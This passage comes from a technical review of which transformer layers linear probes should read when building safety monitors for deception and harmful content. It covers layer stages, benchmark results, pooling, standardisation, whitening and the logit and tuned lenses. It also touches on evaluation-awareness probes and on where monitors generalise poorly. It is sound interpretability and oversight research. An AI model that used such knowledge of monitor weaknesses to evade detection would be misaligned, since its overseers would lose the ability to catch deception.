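2. **Feature engineering.** The layers up to about the midpoint build up features of the text's meaning.
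3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many components together turn those features into candidate next tokens.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The final few layers lower the scores of unlikely tokens and settle the model's confidence.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector w_out to the residual stream, and W_U · w_out gives its effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and barely affects the rest. In the earlier example about tea, it might raise "cup" and "mug". A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens, such as "sink". Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and become more common until the final few layers, where they become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. These late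 changes are substantial because the feed-forward networks also write larger vectors towards the end.

In another experiment, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of the model made its predictions more confident than normal, as expected if those layers narrow down the choice of token.

The most relevant result for monitoring comes from linear probes that Lad and colleagues trained to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At the depth of the peak, the logit lens still gave a very uncertain prediction of the next token, so the models represented the word's meaning before their output was settled. But the probes were weak at every layer, with accuracy below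 about 65% in the five models plotted, compared with 50% for guessing. The stages are also averages with approximate boundaries. Several can occur in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### The best layer on text-embedding tasks

A broader test uses each layer's vectors as embeddings, which are fixed summaries of a text that another program can sort or compare. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Seventeen involve classifying texts, judging whether two texts match, or picking out the most relevant ones. Six involve grouping texts by subject, and nine involve rating how similar two sentences are. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, a state-space model, which passes information along the text through a running state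 instead of attention.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The best layer was often near the middle, and its absolute gain over the last layer, averaged over the tasks, was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model.

Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. They place the vectors of a text's tokens in the rows of a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues λ_i of ZZᵀ, and measure how evenly these are spread:

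S = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = λ_i / (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)

Suppose a text has four tokens. If their vectors are equally long and at right angles, each p_i is 0.25 and S is 1.39, the maximum. If the vectors nearly line up, so that the p_i are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, S is 0.17. Low entropy therefore means the vectors vary along few directions.

In Pythia, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was deeper in larger models and grew during training. Skean and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict the next token filters out detail in its middle layers, which leaves a good balance of meaning and noise, and that the last layers then become too specialised. Image models offer some support. AIM, which predicts images piece by piece, had both the entropy drop and its best accuracy in the middle layers, while four image models that don't work this way improved up to the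 last layer.

The evidence that compression makes intermediate layers best is weaker than the benchmark result itself. BERT and Mamba also did best at intermediate layers, yet BERT's entropy stayed high and Mamba's curve was fairly flat, so compression can't be the whole cause. Massive activations could also produce the drop in entropy. In a 100-token text, a single activation of 2,600, like those in LLaMA2-7B, would supply about 98% of the sum of the eigenvalues even if every other activation were 0.6. Entropy would then be at most 0.2 out of a possible 4.6, however varied the other 99 vectors were. Scaling the vectors to equal length first would prevent this, but the formula doesn't do so. Skean and colleagues also found that entropy falls mainly when a block's output is added to the residual stream, where massive activations persist.

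### How the best layer depends on pooling

Pooling reduces a text's many token vectors to the single vector a classifier usually needs. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested how the pooling method affects which layer works best. They trained linear and small nonlinear probes on every layer of 25 models, using 13 datasets that cover topic, sentiment, customer requests, sentence comparison and multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were encoders, and all had between 66 and 581 million parameters.

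In 383 comparisons on 12 encoders, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. The last layer was best in 23.5% of cases. Across all 25 models, the position of the best layer varied greatly with the pooling method. The CLS token in the table is a special token that BERT-style encoders use to summarise a text.

| Pooling | Best layer in first third | Middle third | Final third |
|---|---|---|---|
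| Average of all tokens | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| CLS token | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Combined sentence pair | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

A likely reason is that single words such as "delicious" or "refund" are strong clues to sentiment or subject, and averaging the token vectors combines these clues even in early layers. The clues reach the CLS token only through attention, which takes more layers.

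Across all 617 cases, the best layer was in the middle third 23% of the time, against 30% for the first third and 48% for the final third. The study is therefore good evidence against using the last layer by default, but it gives little support to a general rule of using the middle. The pooling method can matter more than the layer. In classification, mean pooling beat the CLS token by an average of 8.3 points when each used its own best layer.

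The results for decoders, which most safety monitors are built for, seem to favour the middle layers more. Their median best layer was at 54% depth, compared with 73% for encoders. But Batra and colleagues tested only four decoders (GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B), and only on multiple-choice questions. The best layer beat the last by just 1.6 points. Half of these cases also used a "CLS token", which decoders do not have. If this means the first token, it could not attend to the question that follows it, and the position of its best layer would be mostly noise. In a separate test of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the best layer beat the last by about 3.8 points, but there were only six comparisons.

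### Choosing a layer without labels

The 3.0-point gap overstates what a user would gain, because it comes from picking the best layer after seeing the scores. If 24 layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would still exceed the last layer's by about 2 points on average. Skean and colleagues' gains may also be partly due to this effect, though averaging over 32 tasks reduces it.

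Batra and colleagues also built the Stable Geometry Index, which selects a layer without using the probe scores. It uses unlabelled text and scores each layer by adding four terms. The first three raise the score of layers whose vectors spread over many directions, whose singular values depart from a smooth power law, and whose geometry is stable, meaning that no directions are nearly empty and nearby points spread out in many directions. The fourth slightly raises the score of layers around 80% depth. The table compares the index with simpler rules on the 383 encoder cases.

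| Rule for choosing the layer | Gain over the last layer, in points |
|---|---|
| Best layer in hindsight | +3.00 |
| Stable Geometry Index | +1.20 |
| Most directions in use (effective rank) | +0.45 |
| Always the last layer | 0 |
| Lowest anisotropy | −0.88 |

The index's gain of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54) does not depend on choosing scores that were high by chance, so it is firmer evidence that earlier layers can be better. However, Batra and colleagues compared versions of the formula on the same cases.

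Choosing the least anisotropic layer did worse than always taking the last. So high anisotropy alone is not a good reason to avoid the last layer, at least in encoders. A team with labelled examples does not need an index like anisotropy, since it can train a probe on each layer and compare the probes on held-out data.

### Whether the results carry over to safety

The benchmarks include tasks such as sorting news by topic and reviews by sentiment, which are not safety tasks. But one of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks is detecting toxic comments, which is much like filtering harmful messages. The results should carry over best to monitors of this kind, which look for a property of the text itself.

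Deception is different, because it depends on how a statement relates to the facts and to what the model represents as true. The middle layers would be best for detecting it only if the model had worked out this relation by then and stored it in a form that a probe can read. Batra and colleagues' results suggest that models need more layers to compare texts than to identify topics. With pooling based on averages, the best layer was in the first third in 61.1% of single-text classification cases but only 22.8% of sentence-pair cases. However, Boxo and colleagues' deception probes performed best in the middle layers, which is more direct evidence than any topic benchmark. A monitor may also need to detect what the model is about to do, such as refuse a request, which could become clear only near the output.

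The advantage would also have to hold under the conditions in which monitors work. The benchmarks mostly score average accuracy or agreement with human ratings, whereas a monitor needs to catch bad cases at a very low false-positive rate. A 3-point gain in accuracy could come entirely from borderline cases that a strict threshold would never flag. Benchmark probes are also usually tested on examples much like their training data, while a monitor may encounter a kind of deception absent from its training data. To test the advantage directly, researchers could train probes on every layer with the same safety examples, choose the layer using separate data, and then compare detection rates on new kinds of cases at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

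Such a test would also need an equally well-fitted probe for every layer. Batra and colleagues used the same learning rate and at most 20 passes through the data for all layers, and they do not mention standardisation in describing the training. A few very large coordinates can make this kind of training slow and uneven, so some of the last layer's disadvantage may come from how the probes were fitted.

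## The case that better scaling removes most of the difference

The last layers often have longer vectors than the middle ones and a few coordinates much larger than the rest. Both are differences of scale, which a probe can in principle correct. One view is therefore that the last layers look worse mainly because of how researchers measure them, and that almost any layer would work after proper rescaling. Experiments support part of this view. Scale distorts several common ways of reading a layer, and normalising the vectors has improved language-model probes more than moving to an earlier layer has. But even after normalisation, the best vectors come from well before the end of the model.

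### When scale makes no difference

A linear probe computes w · h + b. Suppose we replace h with z = Ah + c, where A is any invertible matrix and c is any constant vector. Another probe then gives exactly the same scores:

w · h + b = w′ · z + b′, where w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w and b′ = b − w′ · c

If we multiply one coordinate by 100, a weight 100 times smaller cancels the change. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights minimises only the training loss, so its predictions stay the same. Standardisation rescales coordinates in this way. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot alter whether a linear probe can separate two classes. The tuned lens cannot alter this either, as long as its learned map is invertible. In principle, then, rogue dimensions and anisotropy cannot hurt a linear probe trained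 without a weight penalty.

This guarantee assumes that a single set of weights fits the training data best, which is often false. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always separate up to 4,097 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples will almost always fit them perfectly. Many different directions then separate the examples, and the training loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) that gradient descent then tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. This gap depends on the scale of each coordinate, so rescaling changes the result.

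### Where scale matters

Methods that compare vectors directly are sensitive to scale. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new example the label of the closest training examples, using the squared distance Σ(x_i − y_i)². For two random vectors, coordinate i adds 2σ_i² to this sum on average, where σ_i is its standard deviation. One coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 therefore adds as much to the distance as 10,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to scale, which is why standardisation helped so much in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings.

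Most probes also include a penalty on large weights, τΣw_i², to prevent overfitting. If v_i = σ_i w_i is the weight that the probe would need on the standardised coordinate, the penalty becomes

τ Σ v_i² / σ_i²

The penalty for using a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 is thus 10,000 times that for using one with a standard deviation of 1. Holstege and colleagues derive the general version, which uses the variances along the data's main directions instead of those of single coordinates. The penalty pushes the probe towards whatever varies most, whether or not it is informative. The penalty also makes comparisons between layers unfair. Vectors in GPT2-XL grow almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41, so the same τ is roughly 25 times weaker at layer 41.

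Large coordinates also slow down training. Near the best fit, the loss curves along each weight in proportion to σ_i², where σ_i is the standard deviation of that weight's coordinate, and gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. If one standard deviation is 100 times another, the error in the slower weight shrinks by at most about 0.02% per step, so removing 99% of it takes at least about 23,000 steps. Algorithms such as Adam and L-BFGS reduce this problem by adapting the step to each weight or to the curvature, but a strict limit on training time can still favour layers with evenly sized coordinates.

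Finally, computers often store vectors in 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate varies by only 0.1 around 100, saving it in this format can erase the variation, and later standardisation cannot restore it. In float16, the square of any value of 256 or more is too large to represent, so a massive activation can turn a vector's computed length into infinity. Computing in 32-bit precision avoids both problems if the model has not already rounded the values.

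Standardising before fitting a probe is simple. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes doing so for penalised probes on each of a model's 36 layers, using means and standard deviations from the training examples alone. These were saved with each probe to apply to new data. But many published layer comparisons skip this step. *Probing Visual Concepts* notes that most earlier probing work used raw vectors, even though coordinate variances can differ greatly between layers.

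### An example with two coordinates

Difference-of-means probes are especially sensitive to scale. Suppose each vector has two coordinates. The first averages +1 for deceptive statements and −1 for honest ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. We have 100 examples of each class.

The true difference between the class means is (2, 0), but the measured difference in the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 14, so a typical measured direction is (2, 14). The probe then scores a new example as 2x₁ + 14x₂. The average scores of the two classes differ by 2 × 2 = 4, while noise gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1,400.

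If the scores in both classes follow a normal distribution with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Here d is about 0.003, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing. More data helps very slowly. To reach an AUROC of 0.84, we would typically need 50 million examples per class.

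Standardisation divides the first coordinate by √2, its standard deviation across both classes, and the second by 100. A typical direction is now (1.41, 0.14), which gives a d of 1.98 and an AUROC of 0.92, almost exactly the same as a perfect probe that uses only the first coordinate. Unpenalised logistic regression also reaches about 0.92, even on the raw vectors, because its fitted weights are near 2 for the first coordinate and near 0 for the second.

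### Correcting for correlations

Standardisation works here because the noise affects only one coordinate. Suppose instead that the noise n affects both, so that x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the informative quantity from before. Both coordinates now have a standard deviation of about 100, so standardisation hardly changes their relative scale. We can still recover s as x₁ − x₂, but finding it requires knowing that the two coordinates vary together.

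A covariance-corrected probe uses this knowledge. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The table shows typical AUROCs on new examples, again with 100 training examples per class.

| Probe | Noise in its own coordinate | Noise shared by both |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
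| Difference of means, standardised | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means, covariance-corrected | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the second case, more data would not rescue the standardised probe. Even with unlimited examples, its AUROC would be only about 0.51.

Whitening the vectors first gives the same correction. It transforms them so that their variance is 1 in every direction. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that after whitening, if the classes are equally common, the difference of means points in the same direction as the linear probe with the smallest squared error.

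Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. With few examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by these small values greatly magnifies noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, a standard method that adjusts the estimated variances to make them more reliable. Whitening needs no labels, so a team could also estimate Σ from a large sample of ordinary text.

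Neither correction always helps on real data. Holstege and colleagues tested both on tasks with a misleading cue. In one image task, Waterbirds, the probe has to identify the type of bird, but most training photos of water birds have a water background. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points over raw vectors and by 23.6 over standardised ones, so standardisation was about 10 points worse than leaving the vectors raw. In their one text task, which used vectors from BERT's last layer, whitening made no significant difference.

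Holstege and colleagues' explanation is that raw probes favour high-variance directions, where misleading cues often lie. When the useful information lies there instead, whitening removes a helpful bias towards it. They cite Wadia and colleagues (2021), who found that whitening can make models generalise worse. It is therefore worth testing a monitor with and without whitening on examples that differ from the training data.

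### A comparison of layers and locations in nine language models

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, provide the most useful data on how scale and depth combine. They tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. The models have 284 layers in total, and in each layer they read eight locations, including the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, the residual stream and the normalised vectors, for over 54,000 combinations of layer, location and task. For each text, they averaged the vectors of all tokens except special ones, such as the marker for the start of a text.

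The best location was usually the normalised input to the feed-forward network, the residual stream after attention has added its result and normalisation has rescaled it. Odonnat and colleagues compared this location at 60% depth with the residual stream at the same depth and with the last layer's output before the final normalisation. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the 24 tasks.

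| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% | Normalised input at 60% | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
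| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Moving from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream gained only about 0.5 points on average, and it made the smallest Llama model worse. Reading the normalised input at that depth gained 2.44 points, which was 86% of the gain from the best location. Even the best residual-stream layer for each model, chosen in hindsight, achieved only 39% of that gain. Odonnat and colleagues picked the 60% rule after seeing these results, so it may do slightly worse on new models. But the normalised input was the best location in eight of the nine models, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck.

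Their results for individual tasks show a pattern that is not visible in the overall averages. Eight of the tasks involve judging sentiment and ten involve identifying a topic. The average changes from the last layer for each group, in points, are as follows.

| Task type | Residual stream at 60% | Normalised input at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (8 tasks) | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Topic (10 tasks) | −1.2 | +1.3 |
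| Other, such as sarcasm and grammar (6 tasks) | −1.1 | +0.5 |

In the residual stream, the earlier layer helped a lot with sentiment and slightly hurt the other groups. Switching to the normalised input added 1.5 to 2.5 points in every group. Normalisation therefore helps much more generally than using the earlier layer, which depends heavily on what the probe is looking for.

### How much of the gain comes from scaling

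Scaling may account for some of the extra two points because of how Odonnat and colleagues fitted their probes. For the language models, they followed the benchmark's standard procedure, which is logistic regression with a fixed penalty, at most 100 training iterations, and 8 to 16 examples per label. In their appendix, they describe standardising the image models' vectors but mention no such step for the language models. With so few examples, the training data are almost always perfectly separable, so the scale of the coordinates affects which direction the probe learns. Standardising the vectors and tuning the penalty for each layer could therefore remove some of the advantage of normalised vectors.

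The results for image models fit this explanation. With standardised vectors, the normalised input was the best location in only 9.3% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. The best location was usually inside the feed-forward network, after its activation function. But this is only weak evidence about the effect of standardisation. The image models also differed from the language models in their training and tasks, and their probes had far more examples.

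Normalisation also rescales each token's vector separately, which standardisation cannot do. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) explains that a linear probe can absorb three of the four steps in LayerNorm: subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gains and adding the bias. It cannot absorb the division of each vector by its own standard deviation, because the probe's weights are fixed and the divisor changes from token to token. The researchers tested the effect of this step with probes that recover the grammatical links between words from GPT-2's vectors. At the best layer, the probes recovered 77.6% of the links from raw vectors and 77.4% from normalised ones. The difference exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest layers, where the raw vectors grow sharply.

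The division probably matters more when a probe reads an average over tokens, as in Odonnat and colleagues' experiment. A token with a massive activation can dominate the raw average, but if we normalise each vector first, all tokens count about equally.

Massive activations occur mostly at the first token, so leaving out the start marker should remove the worst cases in Llama and Gemma. Qwen3 adds no start marker, so its first ordinary token may carry the massive activation into the average. Consistent with this, switching from the residual stream to the normalised input at 60% depth gained 2.3 points for the Qwen3 models, against 1.8 for Llama 3 and 1.6 for Gemma 3. But with three models per family, these differences could easily be due to chance.

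### Depth still matters after normalisation

The normalised vector in the last block worked less well than the one at 60% depth, so scaling does not explain the whole gap. In all nine models, the best normalised input came from an intermediate layer, at around 70% depth in Qwen3 and 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Odonnat and colleagues also compared the eight locations within the last block. In all but one model, the best of these improved on the last layer's output by no more than the best residual-stream layer did. Changing both location and depth always gained more than changing either alone.

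This result counts against the strong version of the scaling view but doesn't quite refute it. RMSNorm, which these models use, standardises each vector's overall size but not the spread of each coordinate. If one coordinate in the last block is 100 times larger than the others, it remains 100 times larger after normalisation unless the learned gain shrinks it. The last layers of many decoders have such outliers, so the normalised vector there may still be badly scaled for a penalised probe. A fairer test would standardise or whiten every layer and tune the penalty separately for each one.

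*Probing Visual Concepts* comes closer to such a test, because it standardised the vectors at every layer and tried a range of learning rates. The researchers showed simulated traffic scenes to small models that take in both images and text, and trained probes to detect facts such as the number of pedestrians. Accuracy was measured on a scale where 0% is guessing. In one model, accuracy for counting pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 68% at layer 12 of the language part to 88% at layer 16, then stayed level up to the last layer.

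However, the prompt had asked the model for exactly this number, so the last layers needed it to produce the answer. The result shows that standardised probes can work well in the last layers when they detect something the model is about to output. It doesn't show whether they also work well there for a property such as deception, which the model may not need to output.

### Evidence from safety probes

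Scale could affect safety research in particular, because difference-of-means probes are common there. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a study of whether a model represents that it is being tested. For each of six datasets, the researchers computed the difference between the average vectors from testing and deployment contexts at each of 80 layers, then chose the best of the 480 probes by AUROC. They scaled each direction to a standard length, but this multiplies every coordinate's weight by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of examples. If some layers had a large noisy coordinate, as in the earlier example, those layers could have looked worse than they were.

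In a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, David Cappelli reports that the outputs of feed-forward networks separate harmful from harmless prompts two to six times better than the residual stream. The largest gain was at layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, where separation was 0.06 in the residual stream and 0.39 in the feed-forward output.

This is very weak evidence because the measure, 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two groups' average vectors, falls when both averages share a large value. For example, averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a separation of 2. Adding a third coordinate that is always 10 lowers the separation to 0.02, although a probe can still tell the groups apart just as well. The residual stream often has large shared values, so it would score low even if it held the same information. The posted code also uses only eight prompts per group, and it cannot reproduce the feed-forward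 results because it measures only the residual stream.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) offers a sounder comparison because it measures how accurately trained probes classify prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for kinds of harmful content averaged 0.90 accuracy on the attention output and 0.89 on the residual stream. On data unlike the training examples, accuracy fell to 0.65 and 0.60, a drop far larger than the gap between the two locations. Accuracy on the attention output was high at almost every depth except layer 2, as one would expect if many layers can be used to recognise harmful text.

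## Whether the last layers lose information or re-encode it

Even after normalisation, Odonnat and colleagues' probes worked worse in a model's last block than in blocks well before it. The last blocks may discard information that does not help to predict the next token, which is the assumption behind the argument for the middle layers. Or they may keep that information in a form that is harder to read with a linear probe, and a better probe could still recover it. A mathematical limit answers part of the question, and most of the evidence on how the form changes comes from the logit lens and its successors.

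### What a layer can do to information

A running transformer block involves no chance, so the same input vectors always give the same output. Let H_l stand for the vectors of all tokens at layer l. Because H_{l+1} depends only on H_l, it cannot contain anything about the text that H_l did not. For any property Y of the text, such as whether it contains a threat,

I(Y; H_{l+1}) ≤ I(Y; H_l)

where I(Y; H) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing H reduces our uncertainty about Y. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

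The inequality holds for the vectors of all tokens together, but not for each token alone. In the text "Paris was sunny, so the city", the embedding of "city" contains no information about Paris, but attention can add some to the vector for "city" in later layers. A block can only give that vector information that was already in the block's input vectors for "city" and the earlier tokens. A probe that reads a single token's vector can therefore become more accurate in later layers even though the vectors together have gained no information.

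Later layers almost never lose information in the strict sense, although the inequality allows it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts practically never produce the same final vector at their last token. The squared distance between the two final vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of landing in. The distance is not zero everywhere, because for any two different prompts one can construct weights that give them different final vectors. Gradient descent from random starting weights also has zero probability of moving the weights into that set.

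The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but Nikolaou and colleagues also tested real models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Some of this increase may occur because the vectors themselves get longer.

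Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm can even reconstruct the text from the vectors of all tokens at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each, keeps the one that reproduces the first vector, and moves on to the second token. On the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on the same model's last layer and exactly recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts at their best setting.

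So the last layer still determines the exact wording of the text, and with it every property that depends on the wording. But the raw text does too, so this is weak evidence that the last layer is useful for monitoring. Reconstructing the text also requires the model's weights, the vectors of every token and a long search, whereas a linear probe computes one weighted sum. A probe needs the information in a form that it can easily read, and a layer can make the information easier or harder to read.

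In a made-up case with two coordinates, x₁ is +1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false, and x₂ is +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model misreports when the signs differ, that is, when x₁x₂ = −1. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on (x₁, x₂) has an AUROC of 0.5. If a block then computes x₃ = x₁x₂ and adds it to the residual stream as a third coordinate, a linear probe on x₃ has an AUROC of 1. If a later block adds −x₃, the AUROC falls back to 0.5. Neither step changes the amount of information, because x₁ and x₂ determine the answer throughout, and a small neural network could compute it from them.

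### The logit lens

The logit lens measures how readable one kind of information is at each layer, namely the model's coming prediction. Belrose and colleagues trace the method to a 2020 experiment on GPT-2. It leaves out everything that the remaining blocks would add and treats h_l as if it were the final vector:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · Norm(h_l)

In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. In other models the method often fails. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, the method produced no sensible predictions before layer 21 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, even in a version that also ran the last block. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

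The logit lens is also biased towards certain tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over many positions, once for the lens (q) and once for the model's real output (p). They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v

This is 0 if the averages match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times (2⁴ to 2⁵) too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by p. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia's 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

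A layer can contain the prediction even when the logit lens gives a nonsensical result. Suppose the unembedding takes the score for "cup" from the first coordinate and the score for "sink" from the second, while layer 20 stores them in the opposite order. A vector of (1, 3) at layer 20 then favours "cup", but the logit lens gives "sink" unless the coordinates are swapped first.

### The tuned lens

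The tuned lens learns such corrections from data. For each layer it adds a translator, which consists of a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The constant represents what the remaining blocks add on average. The matrix can swap, rotate or stretch coordinates. In the example, it would have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The model's final normalisation and unembedding stay unchanged.

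Training adjusts each translator to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives "cup" 67% and "mug" 24%, the translator learns to reproduce those figures even if the next word in the text is "sink". Belrose and colleagues chose the model's output as the target, rather than the actual next word, so that training would not reward a translator for learning things the model has not.

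Every translator started at the identity, so the tuned lens began as the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens, and took less than an hour on eight GPUs for a full set of translators. The evaluation used 16.4 million tokens of other text and models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the layers of every model family tested, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, and it was much less biased.

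This success shows that earlier layers already contain much of the information about the next token, and that a single matrix and a constant can convert it to the last layer's format. The layers therefore differ mostly in how they encode this information.

The format also changes little with further training. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, these translators matched Vicuna's output about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. On general text they were worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. A team may therefore not need new translators each time it updates its model, though the test covered only one pair of models.

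Later work has applied the idea to larger models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, with six at every layer so that they cover the attention and feed-forward outputs as well as the residual stream. A full translator for vectors of 8,192 numbers, the width of that model, would have 67 million parameters. To save memory, they restricted each matrix to

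A_l = I + s · U_l V_l

where I is the identity, s is a fixed scale, U_l has 64 columns and V_l has 64 rows. Such a translator can change a vector along at most 64 directions.

### How the format changes with depth

Belrose and colleagues measured the change in format by flattening each layer's covariance matrix into a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity between the lists. The matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers just before it.

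Rogue dimensions can dominate this comparison. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and make the layers before and after it look almost unrelated. In a made-up example, two layers each have 5,120 uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1, so their covariances have a similarity of 1. Raising the standard deviation of one coordinate in the second layer to 100 lowers the similarity to 0.02. When Belrose and colleagues left out the two outliers, the similarity declined smoothly with depth. So a few very large values explained part of the difference between layers, as in the scaling view, but a gradual change remained.

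They also applied each layer's translator to other layers and measured how much its prediction error rose. This transfer penalty was small for nearby layers. Across pairs of layers in Pythia 12B, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so translators tended to transfer better between layers with similar covariances. The penalty was higher when a translator from a layer with the two outliers was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

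The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures get worse as the layers get farther apart, whatever the cause. We also can't tell from a change in covariance whether the vector has a new format or new content. If attention adds information about an earlier sentence, the covariance changes even if everything already in the vector is encoded exactly as before.

One also cannot read the change in format directly off a translator. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2 model, restricted translators with a sixth of the parameters had an average KL divergence from the model's output of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for full ones. This suggests that a fairly small correction is enough to translate the prediction. Yet the full translators learned a correction spread over nearly all 768 directions, and the best 64-direction approximation captured only 59% of its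 squared size. Two different matrices can work about equally well because their results need to match only for vectors that actually occur, and only where the difference affects the output.

### Predicting the whole final vector

A related method does not limit itself to the output. For each pair of layers l < m, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted the matrix A that minimises

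Σ ‖A h_l − h_m‖²

over 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The target is the whole vector at layer m, including any part that the unembedding ignores. They compared this regression with leaving the vector unchanged, as the logit lens does, in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT.

The regression came closer to the later vector than the unchanged vector did for every pair of layers. In BERT, the unchanged vectors were useless as predictions of most other layers. The regression also gave better next-token predictions. Up to layer 44 of GPT-2, its top token matched the model's final choice over 20 percentage points more often than the unchanged vector's did, and in the early layers it matched 28% to 45% of the time. In BERT, its top five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically in 85.4% of cases, compared with 52.8% for the unchanged vectors.

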